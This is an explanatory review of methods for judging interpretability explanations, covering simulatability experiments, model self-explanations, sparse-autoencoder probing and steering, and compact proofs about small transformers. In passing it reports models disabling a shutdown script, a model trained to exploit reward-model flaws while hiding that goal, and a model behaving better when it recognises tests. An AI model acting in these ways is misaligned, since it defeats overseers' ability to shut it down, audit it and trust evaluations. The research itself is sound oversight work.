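Another way to deal with leakage is to explain some inputs and test people on others. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) did this with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of two small neural networks. One classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

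In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then reviewed the same 16 examples, now with explanations, and predicted the outputs on the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, the model's output and an altered version of the input. They predicted the output for the altered version, first without and then with an explanation of the original output.

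Hase and Bansal also tried to rule out other ways of scoring well. The model was right on half of the original inputs and wrong on the other half, so knowing the correct answer didn't help. Half of the altered inputs kept their original output. Students had to answer every question, because otherwise an explanation that applied to very few inputs could have scored well on those few.

The students gave 2,166 responses. Without explanations, they were right 62.7% of the time on film reviews and 70.7% on income records. The table gives the change in percentage points after they saw explanations, with 95% confidence intervals.

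| Method | What the student sees | Film reviews | Income records |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Weights for a few features | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor | A rule under which the output rarely changes | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype | The most similar known example | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Decision boundary | Step-by-step edits that flip the output | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
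| Composite | A combination of all four | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

In Hase and Bansal's experiment, only LIME on income records had a clear effect. When they grouped the responses by type of test instead, the prototype method gained 9.5 ± 8.6 points on counterfactual questions, and no other result was significant. That makes two significant results in 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. The intervals are also wide enough to include useful effects, so the experiment doesn't show that the other methods fail.

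The students also rated on a seven-point scale whether each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". Hase and Bansal found no evidence that these ratings predicted correct answers. On film reviews, they estimated that accuracy changed by between −2.9 and +5.2 points when the rating rose from 4 to 5. The composite explanations got some of the highest ratings but did not clearly help the students. If this holds more widely, we can't use people's ratings of an explanation to judge whether it helps them predict a model's behaviour.

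In one of the failures, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but rated an altered version that began "A teary film" and ended "vibrant with devoid events" as negative. Anchor's rule no longer applied because it relied on the word "bittersweet", which had been removed. LIME gave small weights to all the words that had changed, which suggested that the rating would stay the same. After the students had seen explanations, only 7 of 13 responses were correct.

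The kind of explanation that works best also depends on the task. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), robust explanations, which change little when the input changes slightly, were best for counterfactual simulation. For forward simulation, faithful explanations and sparse ones, which mention few features, did equally well except under time pressure, when the sparse ones did better. To predict an output from feature weights, a person has to multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results, which takes longer when there are more features.

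### What a reader can infer from an explanation

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) formally defines counterfactual simulatability for explanations in ordinary language. A reader sees an input x, the model's output and an explanation, and forms a mental model h of how the model behaves. For a new input x′, h(x′) is the output the reader infers, or ⊥ if they can't tell.

Suppose the explanation is that a filter blocked a message because it had both a link and the word "invoice". The reader can infer that the filter would have delivered the same message without the link, but not what it would do with a message asking for a password. An explanation is precise if the reader's inferences match the model's outputs, and general if it lets them infer outputs for inputs very different from the original.

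Precision and coverage can conflict. One explanation might let a reader predict the output for 20 of 100 new messages and get 19 right, while another might let the reader predict 80 and get 64 right. The first is more precise (95% against 80%) but leaves 80 messages without a prediction. Hase and Bansal avoided this trade-off by making students answer every question, but this meant counting guesses as predictions.

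### Predicting a neuron's activity

Experiments with people are slow, so many researchers now use language models as predictors. Bills and colleagues (2023) had a language model read a written description of a neuron and predict how active the neuron would be at each word of a text. They scored each description by the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

A neuron might be described as responding to the word *blue*. For the text "the blue car in Paris", the predicted activations might be 0, 10, 0, 0, 0 and the actual ones 0, 9, 0, 0, 7. The correlation of 0.73 seems fairly high, even though the neuron is almost as active at "Paris" as at "blue" and the description doesn't cover that. Huang and colleagues (2023) proposed stricter tests, which penalise a description both for predicting activity that doesn't occur and for failing to predict activity that does. They also check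 what changing the neuron's activation does.

Even a perfect score only means that the description predicts the neuron's activity. The head of IT wants to predict the filter's output, so she would also need to know how the neuron's activity affects it.

### Models' explanations of their own answers

Language models can also explain their own answers. Such an explanation may have little to do with the computation that produced the answer, but it could still help a reader predict the model's next answer. Several studies from 2026 tested whether these explanations help with prediction, and got quite different results.

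Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) got the most favourable results in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. In a typical test, a language model reads a patient's details, judges whether he has heart disease and explains its answer. Five other language models then predict its answer for a second patient who differs in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. They do this once without the explanation and once with it. The patients come from real datasets, because made-up changes can produce medically impossible patients.

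The study tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, income, moral dilemmas and other subjects. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11.0% to 36.5% of the possible improvement. The average share of the possible improvement was 42.8% for questions about diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas.

The normalised gain could not have reached 100%, because models sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again. Mayne and colleagues sampled two open-weight models repeatedly to find the gain a perfect predictor would achieve. This ceiling was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B, while the actual gains were 35.6% and 34.9%, respectively. Randomness in the answers therefore explains only part of the shortfall from 100%.

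Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that one should not actively intervene when the numbers are equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, although its stated principle would lead a reader to predict that it would continue.

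### Knowledge of oneself, or of the task?

A sensible explanation from any source might help a predictor, simply by pointing out what matters in the task. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, but not by much:

| Family | Gain from own explanation | Gain from another model's | Difference (points) |
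|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have some access to their own decision-making. But about 90% of the gain remains when the explanation comes from a model that had no part in the decision, so most of the benefit comes from information about how a competent model would answer such questions.

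*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found something similar for reading comprehension. Hong and Roth gave three small open-weight models a passage and a question, then had GPT-5-mini predict each model's answer to another question about the same passage. Across 1,204 pairs, seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18.4 to 24.0 percentage points. An explanation written after the answer raised it by only 2.8 to 4.5 points. Naming the sentence that most influenced the answer raised it by 9.9 to 16.9 points, while naming the most influential word made almost no difference.

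Reasoning from Llama-3-8B improved GPT-5-mini's predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and its predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. About three-quarters of the benefit carried over to models that hadn't produced the reasoning.

The explanations may also leak some answers. In one of Hong and Roth's examples of a successful prediction, the second question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning supplied to GPT-5-mini already states that the passage doesn't mention such an office, which more or less gives the answer. Hong and Roth offer evidence that leakage doesn't fully explain the successful predictions. They trained smaller models to imitate the original ones, and step-by-step reasoning was the only kind of explanation that consistently improved the imitation, even though the smaller models saw no reasoning when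 answering new questions.

### Unexpected behaviour in ordinary use

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in models' responses to prompts that came mostly from real users. Such prompts are less tidy than patient records and short passages. When a language model flagged unexpected behaviour, an automated investigator edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour still occurred.

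For example, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma gave the wrong range for the function's output. After the investigator renamed the parameters to a and b, the error appeared in 1 of 30. The original names had suggested a range that the arithmetic didn't produce.

In the test, a predictor reads the original exchange and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit will substantially change how often the behaviour occurs. Karvonen and colleagues kept only clear cases, in which the edit moved the rate by either at least 50 points or at most 15. The two kinds were about equally common. The edits with little or no effect were also plausible, since the investigator had thought them worth trying.

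Two Qwen models' explanations of their own behaviour didn't help any of five predictors. Karvonen and colleagues then trained the models on explanations from the automated investigations. The trained models confidently named specific edits but were often wrong. Their explanations helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate.

They also tested three tools that turn a model's activations into text. One answers questions about the activations, another describes them in a few sentences, and the third lists the active features of a sparse autoencoder with their written descriptions. These tools had done well in audits of models deliberately trained to hide a behaviour. A predictor's score was the chance that it gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen edit that matters than to one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, Anthropic's Claude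 Opus 4.8 scored 0.814 when it saw only the exchange and between 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the tool that describes activations.

In one case, a user asked about the goals of streamers on Twitch, a video platform, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. Changing that default removed the behaviour. But "xqc" is also the name of a famous streamer, and the descriptions of Gemma's activations repeatedly mentioned famous streamers. After reading them, the predictor lowered its probability that changing the default would matter from 0.56 to 0.32.

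The tools' output usually included both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. The activation descriptions gave the cause explicitly for only 3 of 479 edits that mattered. Activations may not contain this information, in which case one has to look at the weights, as with the two networks whose activations had the same correlation for different reasons. But Karvonen and colleagues also consider it possible that the information is there and current tools miss it.

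The trained models did much better, and came close to Opus 4.8, when they only had to say whether an edit would change their behaviour. But a different model trained on the same data about the target did just as well as the target, so there was no sign of the self-knowledge that Mayne and colleagues had found. Neither model had to give an explanation, so good predictions don't require one.

### How the test affects the result

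All the predictors in these experiments were language models. In an earlier study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) also asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, using 50 original questions with seven kinds of follow-up. Explanations raised the participants' average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. In a sample of about 700 predictions, that gain in accuracy could easily be chance.

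In the same study, two language models made predictions. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger model's by only about 15, because the stronger model was already more accurate without them. On the questions that people also answered, the language model made the same prediction as the participant only about 60% of the time. A gain measured with a language model may therefore be weak evidence of how much a person would gain.

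The choice of new inputs also matters. When Hong and Roth replaced a word such as "all" with "some", people correctly predicted 82% of GPT-4's answers without help, which left little for the explanation to add. When the follow-up question reversed an assumption of the original question, they correctly predicted only 36%, and the explanation often didn't address the changed assumption.

If the new input is too far from the original, the test no longer measures whether the explanation is useful for prediction. Mayne and colleagues repeat an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* in which a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains this by comparing their weights. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Predicting the answer requires knowing what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which isn't in the hummingbird explanation.

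All five studies measured accuracy without explanations as well as with them. They differ in how they dealt with the choice of predictor and of test inputs:

| Study | Predictors | New inputs | Further checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and Bansal | 32 students | New examples and altered inputs | Equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs |
| Hong and Roth, yes-or-no questions | 28 people and two language models | Seven kinds of follow-up question | Results for each kind of question and predictor |
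| Mayne and colleagues | Five language models, averaged | Real cases differing in at most two features | Explanations swapped between models |
| Hong and Roth, reading comprehension | GPT-5-mini, with a second predictor for one model | Another question on the same passage | Reasoning swapped between models |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Three language models for the tools, five for self-explanations | Edits with a clear effect or almost none | Results with and without filtering |

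The favourable and unfavourable results are compatible. A written explanation can help when the new case resembles the old one and the model applies a criterion that can be put into words. It helps less, or does harm, when an odd detail of the prompt causes the model's answer and the predictor already guesses well.

Karvonen and colleagues note that scoring well on their test has no direct use, because anyone who can run the model can try the edited prompt and see the result. They intend the test as a stand-in for questions that nobody can check this way, such as whether a model behaved differently because it detected that it was being evaluated. If a tool fails the test, there is little reason to trust its answers to those questions.

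An explanation can contain the necessary information and still produce a low gain if the predictor can't use it. The head of IT, for example, would be unable to use one of ARC's formal strings.

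## Usefulness on practical tasks compared with simpler methods

The head of IT is not paid to predict the mail filter. This month she has to find the supplier invoices that it blocked by mistake. Judged by its usefulness, the engineer's explanation is good if it helps her find them, and if it helps more than the best method that does without it:

value added = best result with the explanation − best result without it.

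Suppose the filter wrongly blocked 100 invoices. Guided by the explanation, she looks for blocked messages with a link and the word "invoice", and finds 90 of the invoices. A colleague searches the blocked mail for the addresses of known suppliers and finds 88. The explanation helped her find only two more invoices than this simpler search. If she had compared it only with opening blocked messages at random, its advantage would have seemed to be nearly 90 invoices.

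In the prediction experiments, the people and models without an explanation could use only what they already knew. On practical tasks, the competing method may use anything, including the training data, a few well-chosen questions to the model, or a word search.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made this criterion the basis of a research programme. Neel Nanda and his colleagues on the company's interpretability team had been trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, but were disappointed with their progress. They now start from a goal that matters for the safety of future AI systems and look for a "proxy task", a measurable task on today's models where success would be evidence of progress towards that goal. They try the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and develop complicated ones only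 when those fail.

An investigation of shutdown resistance shows how much simple methods can explain. In the test, a model solving maths problems in a terminal learns that a script will shut it down before it finishes. Some models disable the script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused about whether the maths or the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they ended the investigation.

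In another of their examples, access to the model's internals did help. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, largely because it had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. Such a change can have side effects, so researchers need to check that it suppressed the recognition and didn't just disturb the model. They had obtained the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders, which the field had worked on for years, did no better.

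### Classifying text from a model's activations

If each feature of a sparse autoencoder stands for one concept, as researchers hope, the features should be useful for tasks that involve concepts.

One such task is probing. A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to predict, for example, whether a headline made the front page. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks and used them to compare probes on the language model Gemma-2-9B. They expected sparse autoencoders to help most when the training data were scarce or faulty, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

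Each sparse autoencoder probe was a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) trained only on the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. The comparison probes, trained directly on the activations, were an ordinary logistic regression and four other standard classifiers, each tried with ten settings. The score was the AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, so guessing scores 0.5.

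Kantamneni and colleagues then imitated an engineer who has to choose a method before seeing the test data. They picked the probe that did best on validation data, which are examples set aside for this choice, and recorded its score on the test data. They did this once with only the standard probes and once with the autoencoder probes added. As in the invoice example, the value added is the second test score minus the first. It can be negative, because an autoencoder probe may score best on the validation data by luck and then do worse on the test data.

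With plenty of balanced data, the engineer chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Autoencoder probes also gave no advantage when there were as few as two training examples or when one answer was rare. Kantamneni and colleagues then tested flipping up to half of the training labels. This would have made the validation data unreliable too, so they compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression and found that it did no better.

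The autoencoder probes often did worse than logistic regression on altered inputs. One feature identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC was only 0.64 on French translations, and it was not active on the French phrase at all. A reader could not have predicted this failure from the feature's written description, "mentions of living rooms".

An earlier study at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes. That study let them read the whole text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the activations at the last token (a word or part of a word). They repeated the comparison on 60 of their tasks, and the result depended heavily on what the competitor could read:

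| Autoencoder probe reads | Competing probe reads | Autoencoder probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Whole text | Last token | 19.6% |
| Either, chosen on validation data | Either, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

The second row alone would suggest that sparse autoencoders are useful for about a fifth of tasks. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes this as a pattern: promising results for autoencoders kept disappearing when the team looked hard for a strong baseline.

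In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a task closer to safety work, detecting harmful intent in requests to a chatbot. They trained probes with some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and tested them on others. They also included innocent requests that look harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous text into capitals. A linear probe scored 0.999 on the new kinds of request. Probes on single autoencoder features couldn't fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 features fit it but did worse than the linear probe on the new requests, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

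The autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations had already lost some of the information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the reconstruction, the probe's score fell by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of request but by 0.048 on new ones, so a test on familiar data alone would hardly have revealed the loss.

Sparse autoencoders helped both teams find mistakes in their data. Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks separated the harmless requests from the harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed this before training any of the final probes, so the linear probe benefited too. Kantamneni and colleagues used a feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences to find wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset. Ordinary logistic regression led them to the same labels, but the single feature did considerably better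 on the mislabelled sentences. This is one of the few clear advantages of sparse autoencoders in the paper.

### Steering what a model writes

A feature that classifies poorly might still work well for steering, which means changing a model's activations while it writes. For instance, adding a multiple of the direction for "baseball" can make the model write about baseball. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared methods for detecting a concept and for steering towards it. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, drawn from existing descriptions of autoencoder features. The methods that need training used 144 examples per concept, produced with help from GPT-4o-mini.

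For steering, a language model judged each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three,

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

which counts as zero if any of them is zero. A fluent, relevant answer that never mentions baseball therefore gets nothing, and neither does a string of baseball terms that ignores the question. The table gives averages over the four layers for a selection of methods.

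| Method | How it works | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Ask a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Train a small addition to the weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learn one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Average activation with the concept minus average without | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Use the feature described as the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
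| Sparse autoencoder with selection | Use the feature that best fits the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Train a classifier on the activations | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | Ignore the model's activations | 0.914 | – |

Simply asking for the concept worked far better than any change to the activations. For detection, counting words came within 0.003 of the best version of the sparse autoencoder without using the model's activations at all. (Language models had written the examples, which may make the vocabulary unusually predictable.)

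The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering. Choosing autoencoder features using labelled examples greatly improved detection but slightly reduced the steering score. A direction that can be used to detect a concept is evidently not always one that the model uses to produce it. Under this criterion, an explanation is therefore graded separately for each task.

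Inaccurate automatic descriptions of the features partly caused the poor scores. If a feature labelled "baseball" actually represents scores and rankings, AxBench marks it down for not producing text about baseball. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested whether better labels would help in *Steering LLMs?*. They matched features of Gemma-2-9B to the topic tags that users had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, and kept the 50 best matches that passed their filters. On several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA did in AxBench (roughly 0.6 for that model). A random sample of 100 features with the old descriptions did about as badly as before.

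This reverses part of the result. Some features have much stronger and more predictable effects than AxBench suggested, but Jørgensen and Hansen tested only the best-matched features. These also steered better than random ones under their old descriptions, so part of the gain comes from selecting them. Prompting also improved with the new labels and still performed better. LoRA might have improved too, but they took its score from AxBench and didn't run it on the new topics. They also say AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but AxBench reports choosing the strength for each concept, so a difference in how the strength was chosen can't explain the improvement.

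The new method also requires labelled examples, and someone who has those could train a probe or calculate a difference in means instead. Similarly, Google DeepMind's team considers sparse autoencoders powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but recommends building a dataset when researchers already know what they want to study.

### Looking for behaviour that someone has planted

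Audits test this kind of discovery by having one group of researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, which others then try to find without being told what it is. In the best-known case, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to do whatever it had learned to associate with high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training. The model had learned to exploit flaws in these programs, for example by putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong.

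Four teams investigated a model with a hidden goal. The three with access to the model's weights and training data found the goal. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show that internal explanations work better than questioning the model. Sparse autoencoders and the training data both helped to reveal the goal, and searching the training texts by meaning was a good baseline for the autoencoders. Separating the effects of the weights and the data would require at least two teams with only the weights and at least two with only the data.

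Planted behaviour may also be easier to find than behaviour that arises by itself. Karvonen and colleagues tested tools that turn activations into text. These tools had done well in audits of planted behaviour, but on odd behaviour that nobody had planted, they did no better than a strong language model that read only the conversation.

Google DeepMind's team recommends hidden-goal audits as a proxy task that tests understanding, since auditors have to work out what the model's goal is. But the team also warns that specially constructed models are artificial enough that researchers could end up studying quirks that don't carry over to real models.

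### The reply from those who want full understanding

Leo Gao replied to Google DeepMind's post within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving his personal opinion. He still wants to understand neural networks completely.

Outward behaviour often isn't enough to determine what a model is doing, especially if it might be scheming (behaving well in order to pursue a hidden aim). Gao compares this to debugging software. A programmer can add print statements and learn a little from each run, or open a debugger and see at once that several assumptions were wrong. Future AI systems will also probably differ a lot from current ones, and someone who fixes a problem without knowing why the fix works can't tell when it will stop working.

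Both sides want measurable progress, but Gao would measure the explanation itself. He proposes replacing a feature's activations with ones simulated from its written description, or applying causal scrubbing to a circuit, and checking how much of the model's performance remains. He says every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of these tests. Researchers use weaker versions for now, which he thinks could be made much harder.

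His main evidence of progress is the size of circuits. A well-known circuit from 2022 used more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words, to explain one simple behaviour. With 64 channels in each head, that makes over 1,500 channels. Gao and his colleagues now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, they do so in models that they trained from scratch to have few connections, so the comparison with an ordinary model is not quite fair, as he acknowledges. (ARC's contribution to the dispute, a collection of tiny networks called AlgZoo, asks for full explanations at a much smaller scale.)

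A commenter on Gao's post doubts that full understanding of a model is possible. The commenter argues that answering a question about a model with certainty requires ruling out any hidden structure that would change the answer, and that no person can take account of all the detail this involves. If the aim is only to give more reliable answers than simpler methods do, the commenter sees no clear reason to call it ambitious rather than pragmatic. Google DeepMind's team would accept a complicated method from ambitious interpretability research if it demonstrably worked on a task.

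### Winning the task without knowing why

Comparison with a strong baseline is a good way to expose results that only looked impressive, as it did for the probes that read the whole text. It also doesn't depend on whether anyone feels they have understood. But a method can get good results without explaining anything. The linear probe for harmful intent is nearly perfect, yet Smith and colleagues can't tell whether the model has a concept of harmful intent or whether the probe adds up many smaller clues. Anthropic's researchers likewise had a very incomplete understanding of Sonnet 4.5 when they suppressed its recognition of tests.

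*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post critical of Google DeepMind's programme, argues that comparing interpretability with simpler methods on practical tasks selects for the wrong thing. Interpretability methods require more resources than methods that treat the model as a closed box, and if both face the same test, researchers will keep whatever passes, whether or not it helped anyone understand the model better. This is a fair worry about tasks such as probing. It applies less to tasks that require a correct account of the model, which Google DeepMind's team also allow. For example, a researcher can use an explanation to predict what a particular change to the prompt or the activations will do, and then try it.

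Losing to a simpler method on a practical task may be only weak evidence against an explanation, because a perfect explanation might also lose. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a dictionary of the model's true concepts might give probes only a mild advantage. Smith and colleagues are now less sure that a perfect autoencoder should beat a linear probe on new kinds of data.

To score a method, researchers need to know the right answer, so they test it on behaviour that they planted, labelled or can easily check, which may differ from the behaviour they care about. Google DeepMind's team give the example of a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that deceives strategically, which is the case people worry about. The team recommend testing on different data and replacing a task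 once it no longer tracks the goal, but researchers have no known answers to test against for behaviour that nobody has yet seen.

The search for missing invoices has the same limitation. Looking up supplier addresses did almost as well as the engineer's explanation, so by this criterion the explanation was worth very little. But with a correct account of the mechanism, the head of IT could predict whether the filter will block a *fatura* from a new supplier in Lisbon, which would not be possible from a list of addresses alone.

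## Shorter proofs and fewer surprises as signs of understanding

Someone who knows how the mail filter works should be able to prove things about it without running it on every possible message. For instance, if the filter never blocks messages that have no links, one argument can cover all of them. So a good explanation should shorten proofs about a model, and the length of those proofs might indicate how good the explanation is.

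In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this on models small enough to check completely. ARC, which funded the work, concluded from it that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. It proposes instead accepting arguments that fall short of proof and measuring how much they treat as coincidence.

### Proving that a small transformer is accurate

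Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each model has a single layer with one attention head, and on average the models get 99.92% of all possible inputs right. For each of them, the researchers wanted to prove a statement of the form

accuracy ≥ b,

where every input is equally likely and b is as high as possible.

Each proof consists of a program that calculates b from the model's weights and an argument that, for any weights, the program's result does not exceed the true accuracy. The argument is short even compared with the list of weights, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of operations the program needs. They measure its tightness by dividing b by the true accuracy.

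The shortest proof shows only that the model is at least 0% accurate, which is true of every model. It takes no computation and is useless. At the other extreme, brute force runs the model on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs and counts the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the model.

To find proofs in between, the researchers reverse-engineered one of the models. Its attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, almost regardless of their order in the input. The largest number therefore usually gets most of the attention, and the head copies whatever it attends to into the output.

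The "cubic" proof uses only some of this. Gross and colleagues showed that it is enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last (where the model makes its prediction) and one other. For the input 5, 12, 40, 9, these are the sequences made up of 40, 9 and either 5 or 12. If the model gets all of them right, it must also get the original input right. The number of cases is then on the order of 64³ instead of 64⁴.

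"Sub-cubic" proofs use everything the researchers had learned. They treat all numbers well below the largest as one group, replace some of the large matrices with simple approximations, and assume the worst case for whatever the approximations leave out. The table shows some of the 102 proof strategies, with averages over the 151 models and operation counts rounded to powers of two.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
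|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without a trick for tightening sums | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Trivial | none | 0% | – |

The last column roughly measures how much each proof leaves unexplained. It gives the number of values one would still have to look up to describe the model's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about the model's structure are right. For brute force, this is 2³⁰ values, or 64 output scores for each of the 2²⁴ inputs. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer values unexplained, which is the main evidence that shorter proofs are associated with better understanding.

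Going from brute force to the cubic proof reduces the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. This is an excellent trade-off, and it improves with longer inputs. For models that pick the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which is 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and guarantees an average accuracy of 88.4%. Going from the cubic to the sub-cubic proof is a much worse trade-off, since it reduces the computation by only another factor of 16 and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 percentage points.

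Several of the sub-cubic proofs assume that the attention scores follow one simple pattern. Among proofs of the same type, the bounds were tighter for models that followed the pattern more closely, and so for models that the explanation described more accurately. Across all types of proof, though, those that used more understanding tended to give looser bounds, because they were shorter and left more out. The tightness of a bound is therefore a fair measure of an explanation only among proofs of similar length.

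If the head of IT only wanted to know such a model's accuracy, she could estimate it by running the model on 10,000 random inputs, with a typical error of about 0.03 percentage points. A proof gives her certainty and shows which facts about the model that certainty depends on.

### Assuming the worst about what is left out

Proofs can catch a mistake that causal scrubbing misses. For example, the earlier risk model computed L + V − S instead of L + V + S. Causal scrubbing gave a perfect score to the claim that the model's performance depended only on the link, L, because the errors cancelled.

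Suppose a researcher has to use the same claim to prove a bound on the model's error. The claim doesn't specify what the model does with V and S, so the proof has to allow for the values that make the error largest. The size of the error is then |V + S| + 2, which is 4 half the time and 2 the other half, so the best provable bound on the mean squared error is (16 + 4)/2 = 10. The gap between this bound and the true value of 4 shows that the claim is missing something.

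Gross and colleagues describe their proofs in the same terms. They set the unexplained parts of a model to the values that make it perform worst, rather than to typical values. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading any explanation of a model's causal mechanism, however the researcher found it, because this method rewards accuracy through the bound and simplicity through the proof's length.

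### Why short proofs give loose bounds

Worst-case bounds can become very loose when many small terms are unexplained. Suppose a model's output includes the sum of 10,000 unexplained terms, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If their signs are unrelated, most of them cancel, and the typical size of the sum is √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. But a proof has to cover the case where all the signs are the same, which gives a bound of 100. A tighter bound would require proving that some of the terms cancel.

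Something similar happened in the transformers. Their attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, each consisting of a simple pattern plus leftovers that look like noise. In the model that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, the combined leftovers change the difference between two numbers' scores by at most about 1.85, which is small compared with the score's rise of about 7 from one number to the next.

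Finding the figure of 1.85 requires multiplying out the matrices, which is the computation that a shorter proof is trying to avoid. The researchers therefore tried several ways of bounding the effect from less information:

| Method | Largest possible effect |
|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices | 1.85 (exact) |
| Bound it row by row, without multiplying out all four | 5.67 |
| Multiply together the most that each matrix can stretch a vector | about 43 |
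| Bound it row by row, in time proportional to the number of parameters | 97 |
| Multiply together the overall sizes of the four matrices | 2,732 |

The scores for 0 and 63 differ by only about 440, so an error of up to 2,732 could reverse any comparison, and the resulting proof would guarantee nothing. In the actual model, the leftovers do almost no harm because they don't combine in the worst possible way, but Gross and colleagues know of no way to prove this without a lot of computation. They suspect that many networks have no short description, at least none that people could read, of why noise doesn't build up from layer to layer.

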